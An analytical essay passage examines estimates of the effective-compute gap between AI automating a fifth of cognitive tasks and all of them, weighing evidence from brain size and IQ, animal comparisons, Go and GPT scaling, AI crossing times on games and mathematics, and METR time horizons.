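The square in the fifth step comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a DeepMind language model. A model twice as big does twice as much arithmetic on each piece of training data. Under the rule, it should also train on twice as much data, so its training takes four times the compute.

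The whole calculation fits in one line:

gap in OOMs = *k* × IQ range ÷ (24 × IQ points per 10% of volume)

Here *k* is 2 if training compute grows with the square of model size and 1 if it grows in simple proportion.

Davidson gives a reason to prefer an exponent of 1, meaning that computation grows in proportion to brain size. People with bigger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times bigger would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime of learning. The effective-compute gap is also smaller if an IQ range of 70 to 125 is enough to span it, because that range is 55 points wide instead of 110.

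| IQ range that spans the gap | Compute grows with the square of size | Compute grows in proportion to size |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 70 to 125 | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

Davidson gets about 1 OOM from this exercise but gives a best guess of 2 to 3 OOMs, because early AI will be far better at some tasks than at others. A calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. The adjustment is sensible, but its size can't be determined from evidence about brains.

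### Checking the 4.5 points

Researchers express the link between brain volume and IQ as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they rise in perfect step. An early scanning study found a correlation of 0.51, but in only 20 men. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples, totaling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24.

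They also repeated the analysis in several hundred defensible ways, varying which studies to include and how to combine them. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26. Strong correlations were more likely to be published, which probably inflated the figure somewhat. But the correlation was 0.31 among healthy people who took the best intelligence tests, so poor tests may make the link look weaker than it is.

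To turn a correlation into IQ points, we also need to know how much brains vary:

IQ points per 10% of volume = correlation × 15 × (10% ÷ spread of brain volumes)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. The spread is the standard deviation of brain volume as a percentage of average brain volume.

Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence in a large British health study. Average brain volume in the same data was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111, or 9.5% of the average. Together, these figures imply 4.4 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume, almost exactly Davidson's figure.

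The match is slightly less close than it looks, because the 9.5% spread covers men and women together while the correlation controls for sex. Men's brains are larger on average by about 1.4 standard deviations. If those are standard deviations within one sex, the spread within a sex is about 7.8%, which raises the result to 5.3 points, or 4.6 with the lower correlation from Pietschnig and colleagues. *The evolution of human intelligence* (2006) gives a compatible figure from 19 scanning studies, in which the genetic part of the spread alone is about 7.8% of average volume. Davidson's 4.5 points are therefore a good summary of the association between IQ and brain volume.

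But the calculation also assumes that the extra volume causes the extra points, and the link could have other explanations. Richer families, for instance, might have children with both larger brains and better schooling. Comparing siblings removes many such explanations. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) compared siblings in a sample of 1,022 people and found that the one with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18. In a second sample of 2,698 people, the correlation for head circumference was 0.19. Earlier studies, each with fewer than 100 people, had found no such tendency within families.

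If siblings resemble each other about as closely in brain volume as in IQ, a correlation of 0.18 corresponds to 2.8 IQ points per 10% difference in brain volume. The next table applies Davidson's calculation to the correlations, using the 9.5% spread, the IQ range of 45 to 155 and the square rule. Using the narrower spread within one sex would make every gap about a fifth smaller.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | IQ points per 10% of volume | Gap |
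|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, lowest | 0.10 | 1.6 | 5.8 OOMs |
| Lee and colleagues, siblings | 0.18 | 2.8 | 3.2 OOMs |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, main result | 0.24 | 3.8 | 2.4 OOMs |
| Cox and colleagues | 0.276 | 4.4 | 2.1 OOMs |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, highest | 0.37 | 5.8 | 1.6 OOMs |

The first row deserves little weight because its correlation, the lowest, is an outlier among the analyses. The sibling result deserves more because it comes closest to measuring an effect of brain size. It implies a gap of more than 3 OOMs, compared with Davidson's 2.

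### What the extra volume does

Genetic studies also suggest that brain size affects intelligence. If it does, a genetic variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ, while a variant that raises IQ may do so without changing brain size. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the genetic sites most clearly linked to brain volume in one study affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of 243 sites linked to intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction.

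The pattern weakened when later studies added more sites. Lee and Morris conclude that volume may only be a proxy for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* reports similar evidence that larger brains raise cognitive ability, but the estimates of the effect from different genetic variants vary by more than chance would explain. We would expect this variation if some ways of enlarging a brain help more than others.

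The second step of the calculation converts brain volume into computation. Across primates, the numbers of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) rise roughly in proportion to brain volume, but the relationship is less clear within humans. Davidson found one study, of 94 brains, in which larger brains had more loosely packed neurons, so 10% more volume meant only 7.7% more neurons. If computation depends on the number of neurons, 10% more computation would be worth about 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5. Davidson left this correction out to be cautious. Including it would have made the effective-compute gap smaller.

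Men's brains are larger than women's by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, or about 11% of volume. At 4.5 points per 10%, men should score about five points higher than women, but Cox and colleagues note that there is little or no difference in average intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of the brain's structure, function and connections probably make up for the difference in size. So even an 11% difference in size does not reliably produce the expected difference in scores when other features of the brain also differ.

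### From a tenth more to ten times as much

The studies cover brains that differ in size by 10% or so, but Davidson's calculation applies their result to a tenfold difference. Brain size has a standard deviation of 9.5%, so nearly everyone's brain is within 29% of the average, and the largest ordinary brains are about 1.8 times the size of the smallest. That range is equivalent to six successive increases of 10%, while a tenfold difference takes 24.

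Very different rules fit the data equally well within the range that researchers have measured. Davidson's rule is that every 10% increase in brain size adds 4.5 points, however large the brain already is. A simpler rule is that every extra 117 cubic centimetres, a tenth of an average brain, adds 4.5 points. For a brain 20% larger than average, the first rule gives 8.6 extra points and the second gives 9, a difference too small for any of these studies to detect. For a brain ten times the average size, the first gives about 110 extra points and the second about 405. A third possibility is that the benefit of extra size fades away soon after the largest brains measured.

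Both rules also give absurd results for small brains. Under the simpler one, a person with no brain would have an IQ of 55. Under Davidson's, a human brain shrunk to a hundredth of its size, which is roughly the size of a rat's by his figures, would have an IQ of about −117. The studies of brain volume don't support applying either rule to a tenfold increase or decrease in brain size.

Another problem is that the calculation varies brain size, while almost all of the variation in IQ among people comes from other factors. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of it. If the correlation of 0.24 held all the way to the extremes, people with an IQ of 155 would have brains only about 17% larger, on average, than people with an IQ of 45.

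Davidson can reasonably ask how much extra size alone it would take to span the human range of intelligence, because the effective-compute gap concerns the effect of scaling up with algorithms held fixed. But that makes the human range an odd yardstick. If much of the range comes from small defects, as in Grace's analogy of cars with broken fuel tanks, an engineer building a machine may never have to span it by adding size.

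### A scale for ranking people

IQ scores rank people against each other. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 155 means that about one person in 8,000 would score as high or higher. It does not mean 55% more intelligence than average, because a score of zero doesn't correspond to having no intelligence. The difference in ability between scores of 50 and 60 also may not equal the difference between 140 and 150.

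Adding up 24 steps of 4.5 IQ points assumes that a point represents the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale, and that the scale extends beyond the people it ranks. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would have an IQ of 200. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so no amount of testing could establish what such a score means. The ranking doesn't include AI systems, and one that scores high on a human test isn't necessarily good at much else.

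The same problem affects the endpoints. Davidson chose IQs of 45 and 155 by intuition, and offered 70 and 125 as an alternative that halves the answer. To choose between the two pairs, we would need to know what share of paid cognitive work people at each IQ can do. Davidson cites no such data, though he lists the relationship between IQ and output on tasks such as research as a subject for further work.

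The upper endpoint is especially problematic because AGI in Davidson's sense has to match professionals in every occupation, which nobody of any IQ can do. A person with an IQ of 155 who has never studied medicine can't do a surgeon's work. Such a person could perhaps learn almost any one profession, but that is different from being able to do all of them.

Here the calculation depends directly on the older intuition. Davidson's two endpoints are the village idiot and Einstein, with a score assigned to each. The brain studies provide no evidence on whether the gap between those two equals the gap between doing 20% of paid tasks and doing all of them.

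### Chimpanzees and rats

Comparisons between species don't rely on IQ. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates from counts of neurons and synapses that a human brain does about three times as much computation as a chimpanzee's. He allows another factor of three for improvements in the brain's "software", its way of learning and thinking. A human brain has about 100 times as many synapses as a rat's, and for that comparison he allows a factor of ten for software.

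He then converts each comparison into training compute in two ways. One applies the square rule to the difference in brain computation. The other estimates how much computation a brain does while it learns, which also depends on how long childhood lasts.

| | Chimpanzee to human | Rat to human |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in brain size | 3 times | 100 times |
| Allowance for better software | 3 times | 10 times |
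| Difference in length of learning | About none | About 30 times |
| Gap under the square rule | 2 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
| Gap from lifetime learning | 1 OOM | 4.5 OOMs |

The allowances for software are guesses, but they make up half of the chimpanzee estimate, measured in OOMs, and a third of the rat estimate under the square rule.

Each comparison also depends on how much paid work an animal's brain could do. If an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks, going from chimpanzee to human covers the whole gap, so the gap is at most 1 to 2 OOMs. The rat comparison instead assumes that a rat's brain could do 20% of the tasks. The gap is then at least the distance from rat to human, which is 4 to 6 OOMs.

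The two assumptions can't both be right, because if a rat could do 20% of our paid cognitive work, a chimpanzee could surely do more. Whether the estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs or 4 to 6 OOMs applies depends on how much of this work each animal could do, so we can't treat the estimates as two measurements of one quantity and expect the truth to be in between.

Real animals have no desire to do human jobs, so observing them doesn't settle whether they could do the work. Davidson suggests asking whether an animal could do useful work if we could control its desires from second to second. A second version asks whether it could do so if evolution had shaped its brain for the work. He thinks the second version is harder to think about but matters more for AI, because developers train AI for the tasks they want done. His case for the rat comparison is only that it's not crazy to think a rat bred for the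 purpose could do a fifth of cognitive tasks. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. His best guess from the animal evidence as a whole is about 3 OOMs, though he considers 1 OOM also plausible.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer of Davidson's work accepted that animals deserve some weight but called this evidence "very ungrounded", because everyone is guessing what such brains could do. Davidson describes his research on the size of the gap as fairly shallow, and proposes studying animals with brains 3, 10, 30 and 100 times smaller than ours. We could learn more from such a study about what these animals can do, but someone would still have to judge how much of a lawyer's or a plumber's job that amounts to.

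At 4.5 points per 10%, the IQ calculation also implies that a person whose brain was shrunk to a third of its size, about that of a chimpanzee's, would have an IQ of 48, close to Davidson's lower endpoint of 45. This puts the person roughly at the village idiot's level, which doesn't fit Yudkowsky's chart, where the chimpanzee is far below the village idiot.

### Whether bigger brains learn from more

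The square rule assumes that a bigger brain, like a bigger AI model, learns from proportionally more data. The reviewer found some support for this in the age at which different species reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats, which have about 250 million neurons in the cortex, reach it at two weeks. Great apes other than humans have 7.5 to 9 billion and reach it at five months, and humans have 16.3 billion and reach it at eight months. The reviewer suggested that larger brains may learn more slowly so that they can take in more experience.

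The reviewer described this as close to two weeks for every billion neurons, but the figures fit this only loosely. Cats take eight weeks per billion neurons and humans take two. From cat to human, the number of neurons rises about 65-fold and the time about 17-fold. Experience therefore seems to grow with brain size, but less than proportionally, so the square rule probably overstates the compute needed for the larger brain. A single milestone early in life may also be a poor guide to how much an animal learns in total.

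The reviewer knew of no evidence that larger brains within a species get more data, and concluded that the effective-compute gap estimated from human brain size should be half as large. For the IQ range of 45 to 155, the gap would then be 1 order of magnitude instead of 2.

The reviewer is right, and there is another reason to use the smaller figure. The 4.5 points come from comparing people with roughly the same amount of experience. A bigger AI model that also trains on more data should gain something from the data as well as from its size. The 2-OOM version counts the compute needed to train on the extra data but none of the benefit. Davidson's lifetime-learning version treats the two consistently, so anyone who accepts the rest of the calculation should prefer it and the smaller gap it implies.

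### Intelligence on a single line

Davidson's main reservation is that all of this evidence puts intelligence on a single dimension, so that a more capable brain can do everything a less capable one can, and more. He calls this objection "very significant" and expects the brain comparisons to underestimate the gap, because AI that is superhuman at arithmetic or recalling facts can start doing paid work long before it can do everything. That lowers the start of the gap without changing the end.

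The reviewer made the same point against the chimpanzee comparison. A scaled-up primate brain would probably overtake humans at nearly every task at about the same size, within a factor of two or so, because its design is so similar to ours. AI has a different design, so it will probably overtake us at some tasks much earlier than at others. The reviewer did not consider this conclusive, because an AI's strengths in some areas might be great enough to make up for its weaknesses in the rest, much as people run more slowly than cheetahs but have found ways to travel faster.

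Even so, the reviewer wanted to keep the evidence from IQ and brain size as a lower bound on the gap. IQ applies to many kinds of work, and practice does little to improve it. Someone with an IQ of 85 probably can't earn a living playing the board game Go but can earn one in other ways, and more demanding work tends to require a higher IQ. The reviewer imagined a chart of tasks, with those requiring a higher IQ from people further to the right and those harder for machines relative to people higher up. Automation has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, but the brain evidence measures only the horizontal distance. The full distance should be longer, so the reviewer called the result a "potentially extremely loose" lower bound.

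That reasoning works if some tasks are both demanding for people and unusually hard for machines. If the tasks that demand the highest IQ tended to be relatively easy for machines, as arithmetic and chess turned out to be, the two kinds of difficulty would partly cancel out, and the true gap could be smaller than even the brain evidence suggests.

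## Evidence from machines crossing the human range on a single task

Davidson also looked for evidence in AI itself. If a system gets better at a task as its developers train it with more compute, we can estimate how much more compute takes it from weak human performance to the best human performance. This is the human range on that task, measured in the same unit as the effective-compute gap. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates the range at about 1 OOM for the board game Go and about 4 OOMs for OpenAI's GPT language models.

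### Go and GPT

The difference between two Go players' Elo ratings predicts how likely each is to win. A 400-point lead means the stronger player is about ten times as likely to win as to lose. By Davidson's figures, the best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur, which amounts to odds of ten million to one.

The AI company DeepMind published charts of how AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, improved as it trained. Davidson estimated from these charts that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points. Covering the human range of 2,800 points therefore takes four (2,800 ÷ 700) to about nine (2,800 ÷ 300) doublings. Four doublings multiply compute by 16 and nine by about 500, so the human range in Go is 1 to 3 OOMs wide.

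Intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play, so Davidson also tried a starting point just below professional level. That halves the gap to 1,400 points and gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs.

The Go estimate rests on better data than the brain comparisons, because the ratings and the training charts are both measurements. It still assumes that each doubling of compute adds a similar number of rating points everywhere in the range. It also describes a program whose design already worked. The comparison with the effective-compute gap is fair, because the gap also holds algorithms fixed. But a developer without a good design can't cross the range just by buying more chips, and for most of the history of computer Go nobody had a good design.

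Davidson had no human rating scale for language models, so he relied on his own judgment of how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much training compute, and he allowed another factor of 3 for better algorithms, which makes about 2.5 OOMs of effective compute. He judged that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. That gives 5 OOMs, which he lowered to 4 because newer training methods get more out of each OOM. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a factor of about 10,000 for the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about 80 for better algorithms, which together make nearly 6 OOMs.

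The "two more improvements" estimate is Davidson's impression. He calls it "extremely rough" and worries that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. In the studies he glanced at, about 2 OOMs of training compute raised scores on large collections of tests by 10 to 40%. To base the estimate on such scores, someone would still have to judge what score corresponds to a fifth of paid language work.

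From the two cases together, Davidson concludes that the gap is probably more than 4 OOMs, with 5 as a very tentative best guess. The evidence from single tasks supports only the two separate estimates of 1 and 4 OOMs. He raised the figure, as he did the brain estimates, to allow for AI's uneven abilities, but he also estimates the differences between tasks separately.

### Crossing times in games and image recognition

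AI Impacts measured how many years machines took to cross the human range on several tasks, instead of how much compute. For each task, its researchers worked out when machines reached the level of a human beginner and when they matched the best people.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Progress after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years (1957–2006) | At least 14 years |
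| English draughts (checkers) | About 4 years | About 38 years (1956–1994) | 13 years |
| Go | Under 19 years | Over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | At least 3 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | Over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | At least 5 years |

According to AI Impacts (2020), machines also took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. On the quiz show Jeopardy, they took two or three years to go from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range at Jeopardy would have taken at least a decade.

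The chess dates come from Elo ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), what was probably the first program to play complete games was rated about 800 in 1957, already a beginner's level. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any person's rating before or since. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. The start date is less certain than the end date because the early rating comes from an unsourced chart.

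Chess and draughts programs reached beginner level quickly and took much longer to get from there to the top. If the weakest and strongest players were as close together as the village idiot and Einstein on Yudkowsky's chart, the reverse should have happened. In Go, machines spent at most 19 years below the human range and at least 30 within it, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). These figures are bounds because the paper could not date the beginner level exactly.

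The draughts dates are the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to 1956, partly because a demonstration reportedly raised IBM's share price. The end date is the year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer and may still have been the better player. Even if either date is off by a few years, machines took decades, not months, to cross the human range.

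Image recognition fits the chart much better. The task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The program AlexNet beat that median in 2012 with 84.7%. In 2015 another program got 95.5% right, compared with 94.9% for a person who had practiced.

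The crossing may have been short partly because the top of the human range was set too low. Millions of people play chess and the best devote their lives to it, but hardly anyone has tried to excel at labeling photographs. A more determined expert would probably have made fewer errors, and machines would then have taken longer to catch up. The apparent width of the human range depends on the choice of endpoints here as much as it did for IQ.

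We can't easily convert the decades that chess programs took to cross the human range into training compute. The classic programs relied on rules and search written by programmers, and they improved through both better software and faster computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which compares versions of the program Stockfish, attributes 30 to 50% of the progress in ratings to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. The decades include the time people spent finding those algorithms, and Davidson's Go calculation leaves that time out.

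### Mathematics, puzzles and longer tasks

General-purpose models have since crossed the human range in mathematics much faster. In late 2021 the best language models got a large share of grade-school word problems wrong. In July 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

Models then began to solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was produced with AI in November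 2026. On December 4, OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, described in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026).

In about five years, AI thus went from failing at schoolchildren's exercises to proving what no mathematician had managed to prove. That is a tenth of the time chess took, but sixty times as long as the month Yudkowsky imagined an "AI arrow" taking to pass from the village idiot to Einstein. The top of the human range is also hard to identify. Proving a famous conjecture is beyond nearly every mathematician, but mathematicians also choose questions and build theories, and a proof doesn't measure how well AI does those things.

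Progress looks faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026), which introduced the test, reported that people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

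Those eight months mostly cover progress up to the human range. A score under 1% is far below ordinary human performance, and a test that people can solve completely does little to distinguish the village idiot from Einstein. The result shows that AI can approach the human level very quickly, which the narrow-human-range argument does not predict, since Yudkowsky's chart shows the approach as longer than the human range itself.

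METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

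The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

An engineer who can finish a one-hour task can usually finish a 27-hour one as well, so the entire advance from one hour to 27 is within the abilities of a single person. A longer horizon matters for automation because much paid work takes longer than an hour, but it doesn't measure the difference in ability between weak and strong workers.

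### From years to effective compute

To compare any of these crossings with Davidson's gap, we have to convert years into effective compute. The growth rate of 12-fold a year combines two estimates given in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025): training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and algorithms become 2.83 times as efficient. Language models took about four years to get from failing grade-school problems to olympiad gold, so:

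OOMs crossed = years × log₁₀(annual growth) = 4 × log₁₀(12) ≈ 4.3

The effective compute of the largest training runs grew about 20,000-fold over those years. Over the full five years to the Riemann hypothesis, the growth is about 250,000-fold (5.4 OOMs).

The first result is very close to Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs, but the match is a coincidence. The result covers one subject, between two levels chosen because they are easy to date, and it depends heavily on the growth rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold to sixfold, which would make the same four years worth 4.0 to 5.9 OOMs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for better algorithms and data together, with anything from twofold to 50-fold plausible. Combined with the fivefold annual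 growth in training compute in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), that gives 6.8 OOMs over the four years, with a range from 4.0 to 9.6.

The 12-fold rate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the training that comes afterwards, which has produced some of the most important recent advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements after pretraining add another factor of three a year. Over four years, that would add 1.9 OOMs.

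The conversion also omits inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, use much more of it because they work through problems at length. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Davidson's outside reviewer analyzed one model of the tradeoff between thinking time and training compute, and found that longer thinking could replace extra training compute over a range of at most about 3 OOMs.

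Both omissions make 4.3 OOMs too low. Without the new methods, developers would have needed even larger training runs to win olympiad gold.

A deeper problem is that the proportion of compute a better algorithm saves can depend on the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's article, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured in OOMs, to changes whose benefits depend on scale in this way. So the number of OOMs between two levels of ability, in Davidson's unit of compute with 2020 algorithms, depends partly on the size of the runs used to compare the algorithms.

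We can convert METR's time horizons in the same way. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that, in two model families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If horizons grow tenfold a year while effective compute grows 12-fold, each OOM of effective compute makes the horizon about 8.5 times as long. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year would then take about 3.5 OOMs. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as in Epoch's best guess, it would take 5.6 OOMs. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the 27 hours models have reached, but they show that current trends are compatible with a gap of several OOMs even within software work.

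### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he said that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He added that his peers had made few clear bets against him, but that one was on this question and he had won it.

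Seven percent of 75 years is about five years, which is short compared with the approach, as the chart implies. But developers have increased training compute much faster in recent years than in most of AI's history, so the last five years account for more than 7% of the distance in OOMs. The comparison also matters little to anyone who has to prepare for advanced AI, because five years allows far more preparation than a month, however long the approach was.

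Some readers thought Yudkowsky had nothing to concede, because the original post was about how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about the time needed to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that the room above Einstein had not been in question.

Readers also disagreed about how fast the crossing should be. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute remembered a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Another reader said that even ten more years would be close to a vertical line on the chart. The chart gives no usable forecast if both a month and a decade would confirm it.

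Another defense is that the distance is short, but the crossing was slow because of how developers train language models. The internet is full of text by ordinary people, so a model that learns to imitate it soon reaches an ordinary level. Text that captures how the most capable people think is scarce, so progress beyond that level is slower. An AI that didn't learn by imitating people might still go from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly. Another reader similarly suggested that models make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge, and that adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would.

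A critic of the imitation account objected that measured progress had not slowed when models reached a roughly human level. METR's time horizons, for instance, had kept growing at least as fast as before. The defender replied that this later progress should be compared with progress within a single training run, which takes a model from random numbers to something like human ability within months, whereas every advance after that requires people to do new research.

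Developments since 2024 partly support the imitation account. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for getting the right answer instead of for matching human text. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that the same may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check. We would expect roughly this pattern if imitation had been holding models back. The new training shortened the crossing, but more than two years still passed between the first reasoning models and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

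No one has tested whether some other kind of AI would cross the human range in a month. This defense protects the narrow-human-range argument by restricting it to systems that don't exist yet, so it gives little reason to expect a small gap for the systems developers are building now.

### Whether a single task is the right thing to measure

Davidson's reviewer doubted that the human range on a single task was relevant at all, because the effective-compute gap runs from the tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest. As a perfect illustration, the reviewer pointed out that AI had already crossed the entire human range in many fields without entering it in others.

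According to the reviewer, the range within a task can be much larger than the gap, because it includes levels of skill that nobody pays for. Only the very best Go players can make a living from the game, and the differences among the rest also reflect practice and motivation. Davidson's shorter Go range, which starts just below professional level, largely answers this objection. The range can also be much smaller than the gap, because it leaves out how much harder some tasks are for AI than others, and starting from a different Go rating doesn't fix that.

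A made-up example shows that the width of the human range on a task and the compute gap between tasks can vary independently. Suppose AI reaches beginner level in translation at 10^24 FLOP and the best human level at 10^26, and reaches the same two levels in managing a building site at 10^32 and 10^34. The human range is 2 OOMs for each task, but going from good translation to equally good site management takes 8 OOMs. Now suppose instead that both tasks take 8 OOMs from beginner to best, and that AI reaches a professional's level in both at 10^30. The ranges are four times as wide, but there is no gap between the tasks.

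The objection therefore succeeds against the Go calculation, which can't even serve as a lower bound on the gap. It is much weaker against the comparison of GPT models. Language tasks range from proofreading to legal argument, and Davidson asked how much more effective compute it would take to go from doing a fifth of them to doing them all. That is the right quantity to estimate for a large part of cognitive work, although he had to guess its size.

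Recent results also support the reviewer's view. If crossing the human range in one field brought AI close to crossing it everywhere, models that excel at technical work should at least be competent at the rest of research. METR tested this by asking models to design evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks. Models of the same generation, trained with similar compute, are thus ahead of skilled people on some tasks and behind them on others.

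Ranges within a task are better suited to predicting what happens in one occupation once AI can compete there. If other work resembled Go, the distance from just below professional level to the best in the world would be 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. At 12-fold growth a year, AI would cover that distance in about 6 to 17 months.

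## Evidence from differences in difficulty between tasks

Some kinds of work are much harder for AI than others, and the effective-compute gap measures how much harder. The most direct way to estimate it is to compare the difficulty of different tasks.

In Moravec's landscape, AI is a rising tide and area represents economic value. A task's height is the effective compute, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), needed to train AI that can readily perform it. The gap is how far the water rises between covering a fifth of the land and covering the highest peak.

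In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Davidson's outside reviewer defined the gap as the highest point on the curve minus the lowest. On Davidson's best-guess curve, AI can do its first tasks at 10^30 FLOP and its last at 10^36, so the gap is 6 orders of magnitude by the reviewer's definition and 4 by Davidson's.

The hardest tasks are a bigger problem. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 99% at 10^34, but the last 1% require 10^38. Those last tasks widen the gap from 2 orders of magnitude to 6. Davidson's AGI only has to do about 100% of tasks, but he doesn't specify how many of the hardest tasks we may ignore.

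### Why some work is harder for AI

Even if the human range is narrow on every task, some tasks can take far more effective compute to automate than others. Almost everyone finds it easy to recognize a friend's face and hard to find the square root of a nine-digit number, but for decades the reverse was true for computers. A narrow human range implies a small gap between partial and full automation only if tasks that are about equally hard for people are also about equally hard for AI.

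Davidson expects AI to have strong comparative advantages, meaning that it will be much better, relative to humans, at some tasks than at others. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists many possible causes. Language models learn by predicting text, which prepares them for some jobs better than others. AI has an advantage in tasks that have plenty of recorded examples to learn from, or that benefit from a huge memory or from working without sleep or boredom. It also has an advantage where checking an answer is easier than finding one, because developers can then produce training data with little effort. It is at a disadvantage where it must apply what it learned in simulation to the real world.

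Even if two tasks require the same skill, they could need very different amounts of compute because one requires more reliability. Suppose, as a made-up rate, that every tenfold increase in compute halves an AI's error rate. A task that tolerates one error in a thousand would then need 6.6 OOMs more compute than a task that tolerates one in ten, because cutting errors a hundredfold takes 6.6 halvings. Davidson's example of tasks that require different reliability is drafting an email and driving a car.

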